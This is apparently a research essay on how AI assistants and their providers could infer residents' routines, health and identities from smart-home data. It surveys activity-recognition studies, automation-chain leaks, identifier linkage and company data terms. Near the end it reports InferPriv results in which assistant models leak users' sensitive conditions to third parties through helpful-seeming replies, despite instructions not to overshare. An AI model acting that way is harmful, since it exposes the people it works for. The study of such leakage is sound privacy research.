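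The team used two public datasets, UCI ADL and MARBLE. UCI ADL covers two single-resident homes, one for 14 days and the other for 21, with sensors on doors, appliances, the couch and the bed. In MARBLE, similar sensors recorded 12 people doing everyday activities. Each person wore a smartwatch that tracked which room they were in, and an app on their phone detected calls.

Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*. They replaced the sentences with a structured list of states and times, and had the model explain each answer in terms a resident could understand. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, with 1 being perfect. The trained network, DeepConvLSTM, learned from 30% of each set of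 recordings, and all three systems were tested on the remaining 70%.

| Activity and recordings | GPT-3.5, no training data | GPT-4o, no training data | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping, UCI home B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Leaving home, UCI home B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Relaxing on the couch, UCI home B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Preparing dinner, UCI home B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Watching television, MARBLE | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
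| Leaving home, MARBLE | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Taking medicines, MARBLE | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| All activities, UCI home A | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| All activities, UCI home B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| All activities, MARBLE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Overall, the language models nearly matched a network trained on recordings from the same people, and in home B GPT-4o slightly outperformed it. The models also recognized some activities that were too rare for the network to learn, such as leaving home in MARBLE. For privacy, the results for individual activities matter more than the averages. Sleeping, watching television and leaving home, which outline a person's routine, are among the easier activities to recognize. The models often confuse activities that involve similar movements, such as preparing different meals, and are poor at recognizing when someone takes medicine.

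These scores come from favourable conditions. Each recording has only one resident, and the researchers supplied the list of possible activities. The sensors are also more informative than those in most homes with a voice assistant. A pressure sensor on the bed, for example, indicates sleep much more directly than a lock and four lamps would.

### Where recognition fails

Both teams left out CASAS, a well-known collection of recordings from homes that have mostly motion sensors. Fiori and colleagues show why with six minutes of data from one of its homes. Motion sensors detected movement near the washer, the piano, a desk, an armchair, the fridge and the stove, and the coat cabinet was open. GPT-4o considered each of these, gave most weight to the fridge and the stove, and answered "kitchen activity", but the resident was working. A motion sensor by the stove detects anyone who walks past,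 so general knowledge about stoves misleads the model. Fiori and colleagues doubt that using a language model is worth the expense in homes with mostly motion sensors.

A trained classifier can do better in such homes because it learns that, for this resident, a particular path past the stove usually ends at the desk, but it then adapts badly to other homes. Karpekov and colleagues reduced the labelling this training requires. Their software groups similar sequences of events without labels, and a person then labels a few typical examples from each group by watching a replay on a floor plan. With labels on 0.01% of the data, it performed about as well as classifiers with full labels. A provider could do something similar, but it would still need someone who could say what the patterns in a given home mean.

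Mistaken inferences can also cause harm. In one case a resident was watching television, and a conventional classifier labelled the activity as taking medicines. When asked to explain that label, GPT-4o wrote that the hand movements suggested handling a medicine bottle or a pill. A profile built from such answers could record a medical condition that no resident has, along with a persuasive explanation. Later readers would have trouble telling the sound inferences from the invented ones. Language models are prone to this because they have learned typical daily routines. Given a long log and a loose instruction, a model may fall back on those routines and report lunch in the kitchen at noon when nobody went in.

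Cost currently limits the most thorough monitoring. Fiori and colleagues paid an average of $0.0085 per window, which comes to about $230 a day for one home with 16-second windows that overlap by 80%. At the same price per window, a provider that ran one query a minute would pay about $12 a day. A provider that ran its own model and analyzed only the moments when something changed would pay even less.

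### What the 2026 studies add

Shi and colleagues address the dining-table problem by giving a language model more context. Conventional software first guesses the activity for each minute, and the model checks the guesses against the sensor events. It then revises them over longer periods using the person's routine, for example by merging fragments of one activity or removing a meal that is implausible at that hour. The system improved recognition of complex activities on public recordings, including CASAS, and still worked when some kinds of sensor data were missing. The routine goes into the prompt as text, so adapting the system to a new person requires no training. An honest-but-curious provider could write that text itself from earlier messages it had kept.

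*Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (2026) reports experiments in which models predicted a person's next activity and its duration, and generated whole daily schedules. The schedules were coherent even without examples, and one or two examples improved the timing. Such forecasts could turn a few observed evenings into a guess about the next week, though a coherent schedule can still be wrong about a particular family.

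The sensor logs in these studies differ from what an assistant receives. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with snapshots of 62 devices at a single moment, much like the result of Home Assistant's GetLiveContext tool. It tests 13 models on finding anomalies, such as a lock left open while the resident is away, and also uses time-stamped sequences of changes. The test is meant to be protective, since an assistant should warn its owner about an open lock, but the provider can use the same ability to identify the weakness.

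On snapshots, Google's Gemini 3 reached an F1 score of 79.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 79.0%, but GPT-5 raised false alarms on only 5.5% of normal snapshots, compared with 29.7% for Gemini 3. On sequences, the best score was 67.6%, from Gemini 2.5, which flagged 78.2% of the normal ones. Flagging every sample would have scored 66.7%, because half were anomalous. The models were therefore useful for assessing a single moment but nearly useless for assessing a long history. In a smaller test, giving them a few worked examples raised the average score to 80.8% on snapshots and 71.2% on sequences.

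According to a 2026 survey, *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, most current methods for smart homes rely on carefully written prompts and on rules that turn sensor events into text, and large models built specifically for this kind of data are at an early stage of development. Most published scores come from models that are at least a generation old, so a provider using its newest model on its own servers could exceed them.

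### How automations give away hidden devices

Even if an assistant has no access to a device, an automation can reveal that device's state by linking it to a device the assistant can access. If a lamp always comes on when a hidden presence sensor detects someone, the lamp's state discloses the sensor's reading.

Wang, Luo and Li measured links between smart-home automations in *PrivacyGuard* (2025). Their software treats each automation as a rule with a trigger, optional conditions and an action. Two rules form a chain when one rule's action triggers the other or satisfies one of its conditions. Rules can also be linked through the air or light in a room. For example, one rule can switch on a heater that raises the temperature another rule monitors. The software works backwards from a visible action to estimate the probability of each hidden event that might have caused it.

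Suppose three rules can turn on a hall light, and all three require darkness. Two start when the front door unlocks, and the other starts when a sensor detects motion. A second automation sends a message to the owner's phone, either because the hall light came on or because a window opened. Someone who sees only the message can estimate whether the front door unlocked, using figures from an abstract example in the paper:

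1. The front door starts two of the three rules, so if the light came on by automation, the execution probability of the door trigger is 2/3.
2. Only this set of rules can activate the light trigger in the second automation, so the chaining probability is 1.
3. The message has two possible triggers, so the probability that the light caused it is 1/2.
4. The inference probability for the front door is 2/3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/3. For darkness, which all three rules require, it is 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

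A second message can strengthen the inference. If a different chain gives a probability of 1/6 for the door and 1/3 for darkness, the combined probabilities are 1 − (1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/6) = 4/9 for the door and 1 − (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) = 2/3 for darkness. Wang and colleagues call an inference implicit when its probability exceeds one half and direct when it is certain. By this standard, darkness is an implicit inference from the two messages together but not from either one alone.

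The method makes strong assumptions. It treats every rule that leads to the same action as equally likely, although a family may use the front door twenty times as often as it opens the window. It combines chains as if they were independent, which causes the same overconfidence as in the empty-house example. It also assumes that physical links always work. In one of the paper's cases, one automation turns off the air conditioning when the household leaves, and another sends a message when the home gets too hot. The method infers from the message with certainty that everyone has left, but on a hot afternoon the message might arrive while the family is at home.

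Wang and colleagues applied the method to 6,975 real automations for SmartThings, IFTTT and openHAB, three systems for linking devices. Of nearly 7.5 million chains of two automations, 7.67% could leak at least one kind of private information, and more than 80% of the leaks concerned people's location or activities. In random sets of automations drawn to imitate households, the average chance of at least one risky chain rose from 3.28% with five automations to 20.97% with thirty. Automations that controlled ten or more devices raised that chance to 30.06% in a set of thirty. Real households choose automations that suit their devices and work together, so random sets may understate how often chains form.

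The attacker they consider plants harmful apps in the home, which an honest-but-curious provider would not do. The calculation still applies to a provider that already has the home's automation rules, and some do. Google lists automations among the information it uses for Gemini for Home, and Home Assistant's optional naming feature sends an automation's configuration to the model. Such a provider can use the state of a lamp or thermostat to infer the reading of a sensor that the owner never exposed. Platform companies need this technique less, because most devices report to them directly.

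### The gap between sensor logs and real prompts

Most of these studies use recordings from sensors that researchers installed, which differ from the messages an assistant sends. A provider behind a home hub may see only a handful of moments a day, with long gaps and no bed sensor, which makes a full timetable harder to reconstruct. But the prompts it receives also contain words the household chose, which are more explicit than anything a motion sensor records. A score of 0.80 on MARBLE could therefore overstate or understate how well a provider could interpret an ordinary household's prompts.

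Research on this kind of inference is scarce. *Position* (2025), which classifies research on privacy and language models, puts indirect inference of personal attributes at 5.8% of published work, and much of that concerns older techniques. Some newer tests examine an assistant's own messages. In *InferPriv* (2026), a model sees a single outgoing message, without the task or any stored memories, and gets up to three guesses at a private fact about the writer. The instructions rule out guesses that merely restate a visible request, such as a need for transport.

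*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of tool calls. It created 1,000 fictional people with 17 personal attributes each and had an assistant use real tools to do travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them. Four language models then acted as a semi-honest observer that saw only the tool calls and their results. The observer guessed 26.25% of the attributes correctly, compared with 17.97% for a model that had no information about the person and relied on general likelihoods. Most of the useful evidence came from the values the assistant filled in and the tools' results. When the observer could combine one person's tasks from all four areas, it guessed 32.77% correctly.

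Most of the home studies lack a comparison with blind guessing. A model can guess that a family sleeps at night and eats in the evening without reading any messages, so a high score may partly reflect such guesses. Duan and colleagues included no tasks that control a home, and their observer could not see the conversation, whereas the company that runs a home assistant's model sees both the conversation and the calls. Measuring the company's advantage would require several weeks of real prompts from households that also kept a diary of who was home, asleep or ill, and a second model that guessed the same things without seeing the prompts.

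## How home data is tied to named people

A provider usually knows whose home data it receives, because the data arrives through an account and the account holder gave a name when opening it. If the provider works out that someone goes to bed at 22:40, it can therefore usually tell who that person is. Even a company that deletes the names may be able to tell that messages sent on different days come from the same home. A single message that contains a name or address can then identify them all.

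### Identifiers in the two arrangements

An identifier is data that singles out a person, device or home. Platform assistants and home hubs send different identifiers.

| Identifier | Platform assistant | Home hub calling a cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details | In the customer's account | In the owner's account with the model company |
| Code sent with each message | A customer token in each Alexa event | The secret key in each request to the model |
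| Voice profile | Optional, as with Google's Voice Match | Not in the prompt, though a cloud speech service receives the voice |
| Home address | Google requests it during setup | Not in the device list, though the OpenAI integration can add the home's location to web searches |
| Network address | Arrives with every connection | Arrives with every request, unless a relay hides the sender |
| Serial numbers and hardware addresses | Amazon's device descriptions include serial numbers, and Google collects both | Not in the device list |
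| People's names in device names | Yes | Yes, for devices the owner has exposed |

The customer token contains no name. An outsider who saw it would learn nothing about the customer, but Amazon issued it and can match it to an account.

The API key that a home hub uses also ties its data to a person, because people typically register for a key with a user ID and an email address, as Huang and colleagues point out. The key belongs to an account, so if the owner also uses that account for a programming project, the company can connect the project with data about the bedroom lights.

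A platform account usually links home data to other information about a person. Google records how people use its home devices with YouTube, Maps, Calendar and its other services, so the account that contains the thermostat's history may also contain a person's appointments. When customers move their older Nest accounts to Google, Google attaches their Nest data to their Google account.

A voice profile is a stored description of how a person's voice sounds, which software uses to recognize who is speaking. Google offers Voice Match, and on some displays Face Match, so that the assistant can give each person their own results. A voice profile also ties a request, such as one for the bathroom light at 2 am, to a particular resident rather than just to the home. Turning Voice Match off removes that label, but any recording the company receives still contains the voice, so an honest-but-curious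 company that kept recordings could try to sort them by speaker.

Device names can reveal people who are not named in the account details. A device called "Emma's lamp" in David's account suggests that he has a partner or daughter called Emma, and the lamp's room may show which she is. The company receives Emma's name without anyone deciding to share it.

### Why deleting names leaves messages linked

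Linkability is the ability to tell that separate messages come from the same household or person, even without a name. Suppose a company deletes the account name, token and network address from its stored prompts, but Tuesday's and Wednesday's prompts both still list a lock in the hallway, a nursery with "Mia's Night Light" and a script for when the last adult goes to bed. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that they came from the same home.

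The number of matching facts needed to single out a home grows slowly with the number of homes. A fact that is true of a share p of homes carries −log₂ p bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one home among a million takes about 20 bits. The shares in the table below are invented.

| What two sets of messages have in common | Share of homes | Bits | Other homes expected to match, out of a million |
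|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix of locks, lights and other devices | 1 in 64 | 6 | 15,625 |
| A device with the name Mia | 1 in 256 | 8 | 61 |
| A room called Nursery | 1 in 16 | 4 | 4 |
| A bedtime request at about the same hour | 1 in 4 | 2 | 1 |

Like the first estimate for the empty house, this calculation treats related facts as independent. A home with a child's name on a lamp is much more likely to have a nursery. If half of such homes have one, the nursery adds one bit of identifying information instead of four, and about eight other homes would match. To tell them apart, the provider could compare a few more evenings or look for the wording of the bedtime script, which probably appears in no other home.

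Replacing "Mia's Night Light" with "light 3" would remove the most distinctive fact in the table but leave the mix of devices, the rooms and the hours. However, many homes have only a "kitchen light" and a "living room light", and their lists would match thousands of others. People with many devices and carefully written descriptions are the most exposed to linking.

An owner who closes an account with a model company and opens another under a different email address could still be linked to the old account. The hub sends the same device list with the new API key, so the company could recognize the home from the first prompt.

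Once the messages form a group, a single identifying message is enough to name the household, such as a taxi order with an address, a reminder about a named person's hospital appointment, or a web search with a location attached. Similarly, a persistent identifier can link a supposedly temporary one to earlier records. *In the Room Where It Happens*, by Girish, Hu and colleagues, reports that the app for Blueair's air purifiers uploaded the purifier's hardware address together with the phone's approximate location and advertising ID. Android users can reset the advertising ID to escape tracking, but the hardware address stays the same, so the company can link the new ID to the old history.

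Language models make this matching easier to attempt because they can compare free text. Older matching software worked best on tables with the same columns, and would not recognize that "Mia's Night Light" in one log and "our daughter's lamp" in another might be the same object. Duan and colleagues' observer guessed better when it had one person's tasks from all four areas, but the researchers had already grouped those tasks, so the result does not show how often a model could link them on its own. A direct test would take prompts from the same homes in two different months, remove every account identifier, and count a model's correct and incorrect matches. Incorrect matches matter as much as correct ones because they would put one family's illness or absence in another family's record.

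### Is a smart home as unique as one in 1.12 million?

The best-known measurement of how distinctive smart homes are comes from Girish and colleagues' 2023 paper. They used data from IoT Inspector, software that volunteers ran to record traffic on their own home networks. The sample covered 12,669 devices in 3,860 households. The researchers looked at the unencrypted announcements that devices make so that other devices on the same Wi-Fi can find them, and searched these for three kinds of identifier:

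- People's names, found by searching for a word followed by an apostrophe, an "s" and another word, as in a television labelled with someone's room.
- UUIDs, long codes that software uses to label a device or service.
- MAC addresses, the hardware numbers that devices use on a local network.

The researchers measured distinctiveness in bits, using −log₂(1/N), where N is the number of distinct values of an identifier. For comparison, the text that a web browser sends to describe itself carries about 10.5 bits. They also counted how many homes in the sample each identifier singled out.

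| Identifiers exposed | Homes | Share of those homes that were unique | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2 | 50.0% | 3.4 |
| UUID | 2,814 | 94.2% | 8.9 |
| MAC address | 572 | 94.4% | 7.8 |
| Name and UUID | 22 | 81.8% | 12.3 |
| UUID and MAC address | 1,182 | 95.6% | 16.7 |
| Name, UUID and MAC address | 2 | 100.0% | 20.1 |

The 20.1 bits for homes that expose all three identifiers correspond to one home in about 1.12 million (2^20.1). This figure is weak because it rests on two homes and adds the values for the three separate identifiers, which is correct only if they are independent. In both homes the device was a Roku television whose MAC address formed part of its UUID, so the sum counts the MAC address twice. Without the MAC address, the total is 12.3 bits, or about one home in 5,000.

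The shares in the larger groups are much firmer evidence. UUIDs singled out 94.2% of the 2,814 homes that exposed them, or about 2,650 homes. Girish and colleagues' conference slides give 94.2% as the share of all households in the data, but 2,650 is about 69% of the 3,860 total. Either way, UUIDs singled out most homes in the sample, although the median home had only three devices. Personal names turned up in at most 26 homes, though the search would have missed names written any other way.

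The median home contributed less than an hour of data, so the study doesn't show that the codes stay the same for long. A code that changed every month would be little use for tracking a family over a year. Signify, which makes Philips Hue lights, told the researchers that it would replace its UUID with a randomly chosen one.

These figures apply to cloud assistants only by analogy, because the researchers studied traffic inside home networks. An app on a resident's phone can pick up the announcements, but a model company that receives prompts from a home hub can't. The hub's device list contains no UUIDs or MAC addresses. Like the announcements, it stays much the same from day to day and differs between homes, but the researchers did not measure how distinctive such lists are.

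The analogy is closer for platform companies, because they receive some of the same codes. In laboratory tests with an Android phone, Girish and colleagues found that the Alexa app collected the MAC addresses of devices set up with Alexa and the identifier of a Philips Hue bridge. It also collected the MAC address of a Meross smart plug that nobody had connected to Alexa. Amazon already has the customer's account, so it hardly needs these codes to recognize a home, but it could use them to connect two accounts at one address or to recognize a secondhand device.

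### Apple's random identifiers

Apple attaches Siri requests and their stored transcripts to a random code that it does not tie to the customer's Apple Account or email address. The device generates this code and changes it several times an hour, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* gives the same description for people who agree to share their recordings.

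A company can link fewer requests to one device when the device's random identifier changes more often. Apple (2019) described an earlier arrangement in which the company separated a device's data from its random identifier after six months. Until then, Apple could tell which requests came from the same device, even if it did not know whose device it was. Under the newer terms, the two commands in Huang and colleagues' example, television at 9 pm and bed at 10 pm, would arrive under different identifiers. A company that relied on the identifiers alone could not link the two commands and learn the routine.

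Amazon and Google have built their assistants around user accounts. Apple (2025) said it believed its process, which avoids the account, was unique among digital assistants. Apple can do this partly because the iPhone stores a history of the user's requests and may use it to personalize Siri, so Apple's servers have less need to identify the user.

The codes do not remove every link. Along with a request, a device may send Apple the names of the home's accessories, scenes and shared members, as well as contacts' nicknames and relationships, such as "my dad". Apple's terms also put this information under a random identifier, but don't describe that identifier as changing several times an hour. Accessory names could also link requests to one another, as a hub's device list can. Apple also receives the network address, which it may use to estimate the user's region. Apple states that it uses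 the contextual data only to understand requests and recognize speech, but this commitment does not limit what it receives.

When Siri passes a request to another company's app, that company's terms govern the data, and the user may be logged in there by name. Apple released a rebuilt Siri with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). The February terms predate that release, so they are better evidence about the older assistant than about the new one.

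With a design like Apple's, the company can't tell which records are yours, so it will have difficulty showing them to you or deleting them if you ask. Apple's settings let people delete the transcripts stored on their own device, whereas Google customers can review and delete past voice interactions through their accounts.

### People who have no account

Partners, children, guests, tenants and carers use the same rooms and switches as the account holder, and their data goes into that person's account. They did not accept the terms, and they may not know that the account exists.

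The company sometimes records a person without an account as a separate individual. Google's Nest cameras can learn to recognize familiar faces and alert the owner to familiar and unknown people, if the owner turns the feature on and local rules allow it. The cameras could learn to recognize a carer who comes every weekday, with a time recorded for each visit. Google tells owners that they may need consent to scan visitors' faces, depending on where they live, but its page describes no way for a visitor to confirm or refuse.

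In other cases, a device records data under the wrong person's name. The Nest Hub's sleep tracking monitors the place where the account holder usually lies, so children or other family members who sleep there affect the record. The device may also attribute a nearby person's coughs or snores to the account holder. A partner whose cough enters the account holder's health data this way has no account through which to correct it. The partner may be able to delete the latest night's record on the device, since anyone with access to the display, including a guest, can review and delete it. Google instructs owners to inform people nearby and get their permission before turning the feature on.

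If someone without an account coughs and the cough is recorded under the account holder's name, that person has some protection because the company does not know who coughed. The protection is slight when only a few people could have done so. If the account holder lives with one other adult, and a bedside lamp is labeled with that adult's name, the company can make a good guess.

Phones add another way to tell people apart. Girish and colleagues note that a device that scans the home network frequently could notice smartphones arriving and leaving, and so learn who visits and when. A guest could be recognized this way without speaking to the assistant or touching a switch. In the researchers' laboratory, Google's speakers and hubs sent one kind of discovery message, which looks for other devices, every 20 seconds, while Amazon's Echo speakers sent the same kind every two to three hours. The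 researchers observed these messages but did not find that either company compiled lists of visitors.

In a rented home, the account can identify the wrong person. If the landlord set up the lock, thermostat and speaker, the company holds the tenant's bedtimes alongside the landlord's name and payment details. If the company assumed that all the data described the account holder, it would build a false profile of the landlord. But it might notice that the landlord's own home has a different routine, and that the voice, the requests and the names of any new devices changed when the tenant moved in. It could then identify the tenant as a separate person and learn their name from one delivery order. The tenant would find this hard to prevent because the settings that limit collection belong to the landlord's account.

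A home hub still ties requests to a named person, though not always to the one who spoke. One person usually holds the API key, so a teenager's question to the hallway speaker or a visiting nurse's request for more light may reach the model company under a parent's account. The company has no face or voice profile for these speakers unless the owner sends it images or recordings. But it does receive their words, the room they spoke from and the time, and a sentence such as "I'm here to change the dressing" reveals the speaker's role and that there is a patient in the house.

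## What providers do with the data, and who else receives it

Under the honest-but-curious model, the provider keeps every message and studies it. Real companies publish terms that limit how long they keep a household's data, what they do with it and who may read it. A household has almost no way to check whether a company follows its terms. Regulators, courts and journalists have sometimes been able to check, and they found that companies did not always comply.

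### How long Google and Amazon keep the data

Google keeps requests to Gemini for Home for 18 months unless the user chooses another period. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, users can shorten this to 3 months, extend it to 36, or stop automatic deletion. They can also turn off the Home History setting, but Google still stores their requests for up to 24 hours to run the service, keep it secure and process feedback. One day of requests can reveal what a household did that evening, but a company that deletes them daily can't compare the household's evenings over several months.

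Home History covers the household's use of the assistant. If someone turns the dial on a Nest thermostat, Google treats the change as device usage data, which does not appear in the user's activity log. The activity settings do not affect whether Google collects this data or how long it keeps it, and Google deletes it when the customer deletes the account. Turning off Home History would therefore not stop Google from recording that somebody turns the dial down at 22:40 every night.

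According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, customers can choose to have recordings, transcripts and typed requests deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. They can also choose not to have recordings saved. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing each request, but keeps the text for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation.

| Data | Default | Shortest automatic setting |
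|---|---|---|
| Requests to Gemini for Home | Google deletes them after 18 months | Up to 24 hours, with Home History off |
| Alexa voice recordings | Amazon keeps them until the customer deletes them or sets a limit | Amazon deletes them after processing |
| Alexa transcripts and typed requests | As for recordings | 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation |
| States and usage of other makers' devices linked to Alexa | As for recordings | 3 months |

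Deleting a conversation with Alexa does not delete everything that came from it. Amazon may keep records of the actions Alexa took, so a customer can delete the words "I'm off to bed" while Amazon retains a record that Alexa locked the door. Amazon may also keep copies that it has stripped of identifying details and no longer links to an account.

A more important gap in the limit on device history is that Amazon may still keep aggregated information about how customers use their devices over time, even when they have the history deleted automatically. Amazon's examples are a household's habit of lowering the heating at night and a lamp that tends to be on in the evenings. Such routines can reveal when a household goes to bed, even after the individual thermostat readings are deleted.

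Amazon already uses smart-home data to infer when customers are away. Its Hunches feature combines the states of a home's devices with requests to Alexa and signals such as the customer's location, and can turn off the lights when it determines that the customer is out. Amazon enables Hunches by default, including some of the automatic actions, but customers can turn it off.

### Training and human review

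While Home History is on, Google uses requests to Gemini for Home to develop its services, including training generative AI models. Human reviewers may read and annotate some of the interactions. Google removes identifying details first, and does not show reviewers recordings, video or personally identifiable information without separate consent. It is harder for software to anonymize a description of an illness or a family quarrel than to delete a name. Google advises users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, but this is hard to follow because a home assistant is useful largely when people tell it what is happening at home.

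Google treats visitors more cautiously than residents. It does not train its models on the recordings or transcripts of unidentified guests, although it stores the text temporarily to fix technical problems. Home History is off by default for teenagers above the age of consent where they live, and younger children cannot turn it on. These protections depend on whether Google can recognize the speaker. A resident who never sets up Voice Match may count as an unidentified guest, but setting it up lets Google keep a history under their name.

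Amazon trains its machine learning models on customers' interactions with Alexa, and people review what it calls an extremely small sample, which could still be many requests, since it gives no figure. Customers can restrict the use of their voice recordings for improving the service, but Amazon describes that control only for recordings. The company may also keep using a system trained on a customer's data after the customer deletes that data. According to the October 2026 version of Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, when a customer clicks the thumbs-down icon or tells Alexa to report an issue, Amazon receives a copy of the related text and keeps it even if the customer later deletes the conversation.

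### Advertising

Google's advertising rules depend on which assistant a household has. With the older Google Assistant, Google can use the text of voice requests to infer the user's interests for personalized ads. Google says it does not use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads. That promise does not cover other services, so when someone asks for a song, the music service's own terms apply to the request. Because Google is introducing Gemini for Home gradually, neighbours with the same speaker may have different terms.

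Google does not use video footage, recordings or readings from home sensors to personalize ads. It treats changes to devices less consistently. Adjusting a Nest thermostat by hand does not influence ads, but telling the Google Assistant to set it to 70 degrees may, even though both actions disclose the same thing about the household. Google also allows itself to promote an energy-saving program to customers based on their thermostat use or temperature readings, which it classes as keeping them informed about its own products and services.

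Amazon's terms are looser. A person who asks Alexa for recipe ideas may see ads for cooking utensils. Customers can turn off Amazon's interest-based ads on Alexa, but this does not affect ads in services such as Fire TV, even when customers control those services through Alexa. Google has an exclusion for sensor readings, but Amazon's answers about advertising contain no comparable one for device states, so it is unclear whether a thermostat's history can influence an ad. According to Washington University in St. Louis, its computer scientist Umar Iqbal has studied how Amazon infers people's interests from their use of smart speakers and then targets ads at them.

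### The services that home hubs call

In the Home Assistant forum thread *Privacy concerns using an LLM with Assist?*, an owner who had turned off several Alexa speakers asked whether connecting Claude to the hub would expose their data in the same way. One reply was that it was basically the same. Another was that providers of free cloud models would train on everything, while the contracts for paid models rule this out. The companies' terms support the second reply for some services, but the details vary.

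The difference between free and paid use matters most for Google. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google does not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but it does use prompts sent through the free allowance, and human reviewers may read them. Google disconnects these prompts from the account and API key before review, but a hub's prompt would still contain "Mia's Night Light" and the sentence about the last adult going to bed, because the household wrote those words. A later version of the terms gives free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom the same data protections as paying customers, but does not extend them to free users in the United States.

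OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. It does keep logs to detect abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Longer storage is possible if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to protect its services or other people. What else OpenAI keeps depends on which of its interfaces the hub's software calls:

- The newer Responses interface stores each response for at least 30 days by default, unless the software tells it not to.
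- The Conversations interface keeps data until the customer deletes it.
- The transcription interface keeps neither the recording nor the text in abuse logs, so OpenAI may hold a command's wording longer than the voice that spoke it.

OpenAI may also keep data derived from the hub's device list. To respond faster, it may store encrypted intermediate results from the start of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, so that the model can reuse them. These results are numbers calculated from the text, and they contain information about it.

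Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It makes exceptions for features whose storage the customer controls, for enforcing its usage policy and for legal obligations. A hub owner who uses either company's service therefore usually has a month of prompts stored there, which is enough to show a weekly pattern. But the company doesn't receive the stream of change reports that Amazon does, and under the standard terms it has a much shorter record.

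### Why households rarely get zero retention

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI requires prior approval and directs interested customers to its sales team. Anthropic limits the arrangement to some enterprise customers and still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check messages for misuse. Someone who opened an account to control their own smart home is unlikely to qualify.

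Safety monitoring has also made zero data retention harder to offer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, which a provider cannot compare if it has deleted them. Anthropic now keeps data for 30 days when organizations with zero retention use its most capable models. OpenAI is introducing a system that looks for patterns in data stored by the customer, or stored by OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer holds. The system reports only the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI's staff. To use it, customers must configure storage and meet other technical conditions.

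Even under zero retention, OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags for manual review. If a household's hub sends pictures from inside the home and the classifier makes a mistake, a stranger could review an innocent photograph of a child in the bath.

### Device makers, add-ons and model suppliers

The maker of a lamp or lock usually keeps its own copy of the data it reports to Amazon. Deleting the device history in the Alexa app does not delete that copy, so a household with devices from six makers may have to send seven deletion requests, one to Amazon and one to each maker.

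Add-on developers receive the content of requests, often as text, but not the voice recording. If someone makes a request without naming an add-on, Amazon may send the request's content to several add-ons and then launch the one that seems best able to respond. Developers also receive an advertising ID that differs for each developer and device. Customers can tell developers not to use this ID for personalized ads, but Amazon relies on developers to comply. When Alexa recognizes a voice, an add-on may receive a number that distinguishes that person from others in the household.

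With Alexa+, Amazon may now also give an add-on relevant information from the customer's other interactions with Amazon services. Amazon gives the example of a music service that receives earlier discussions of snorkelling gear and beach destinations to make a holiday playlist. The *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) allow Amazon to exchange information about a customer's smart-home devices with an outside service that the customer uses, and do not limit this to services that control those devices.

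Google shares personal data with partners such as energy and insurance companies when a customer signs up for a joint program and gives permission. The customer may get a discount. Depending on what the program shares, an insurer could learn how often a house is empty.

The companies that make the language models may also receive data. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* lists Claude among the models behind Alexa+, and Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* confirms that its services, including voice assistants, may run on other companies' models. Amazon hosts these models itself, so Claude's maker, Anthropic, does not necessarily receive Alexa users' prompts. The disclosure does not specify which data, if any, goes to the makers, and Amazon can change models without telling customers which one handled a request.

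### What recipients can deduce from an assistant's messages

Some recipients see only a message the assistant wrote. A heating engineer might receive a request for a morning appointment, with a note that the bedroom must stay warm during the repair. The engineer may suspect that someone is ill, even though the note doesn't mention illness.

*InferPriv* measures how often this happens. The researchers created ten fictional people and gave an assistant stored facts about each one, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The assistant then replied to routine messages about travel, meals or meetings, none of which required those records. A second model, acting as an honest-but-curious recipient, read the replies and tried to name the attribute.

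A guesser is sometimes right by luck, so the researchers repeated each test without the sensitive records. I is 1 if the guesser names the attribute from at least one of five replies, and 0 otherwise. I₀ is the same quantity for replies written without the records. The leakage rate is the average of I − I₀ over all cases. The table gives the rate when the guesser has three guesses per reply. In the first two columns, the researchers instructed the assistant not to overshare.

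| Assistant's model | Replies named the attribute | Guesser deduced it | Guesser deduced it, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

The instruction nearly eliminated open disclosure in the first three models, but the assistants still gave clues by volunteering helpful requests, such as a meal without added salt or a refrigerator for medication. Removing the name of the condition from the stored records made no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol, which leaked in 25.3% of cases because the remaining details, such as a list of medical supplies, pointed to the condition.

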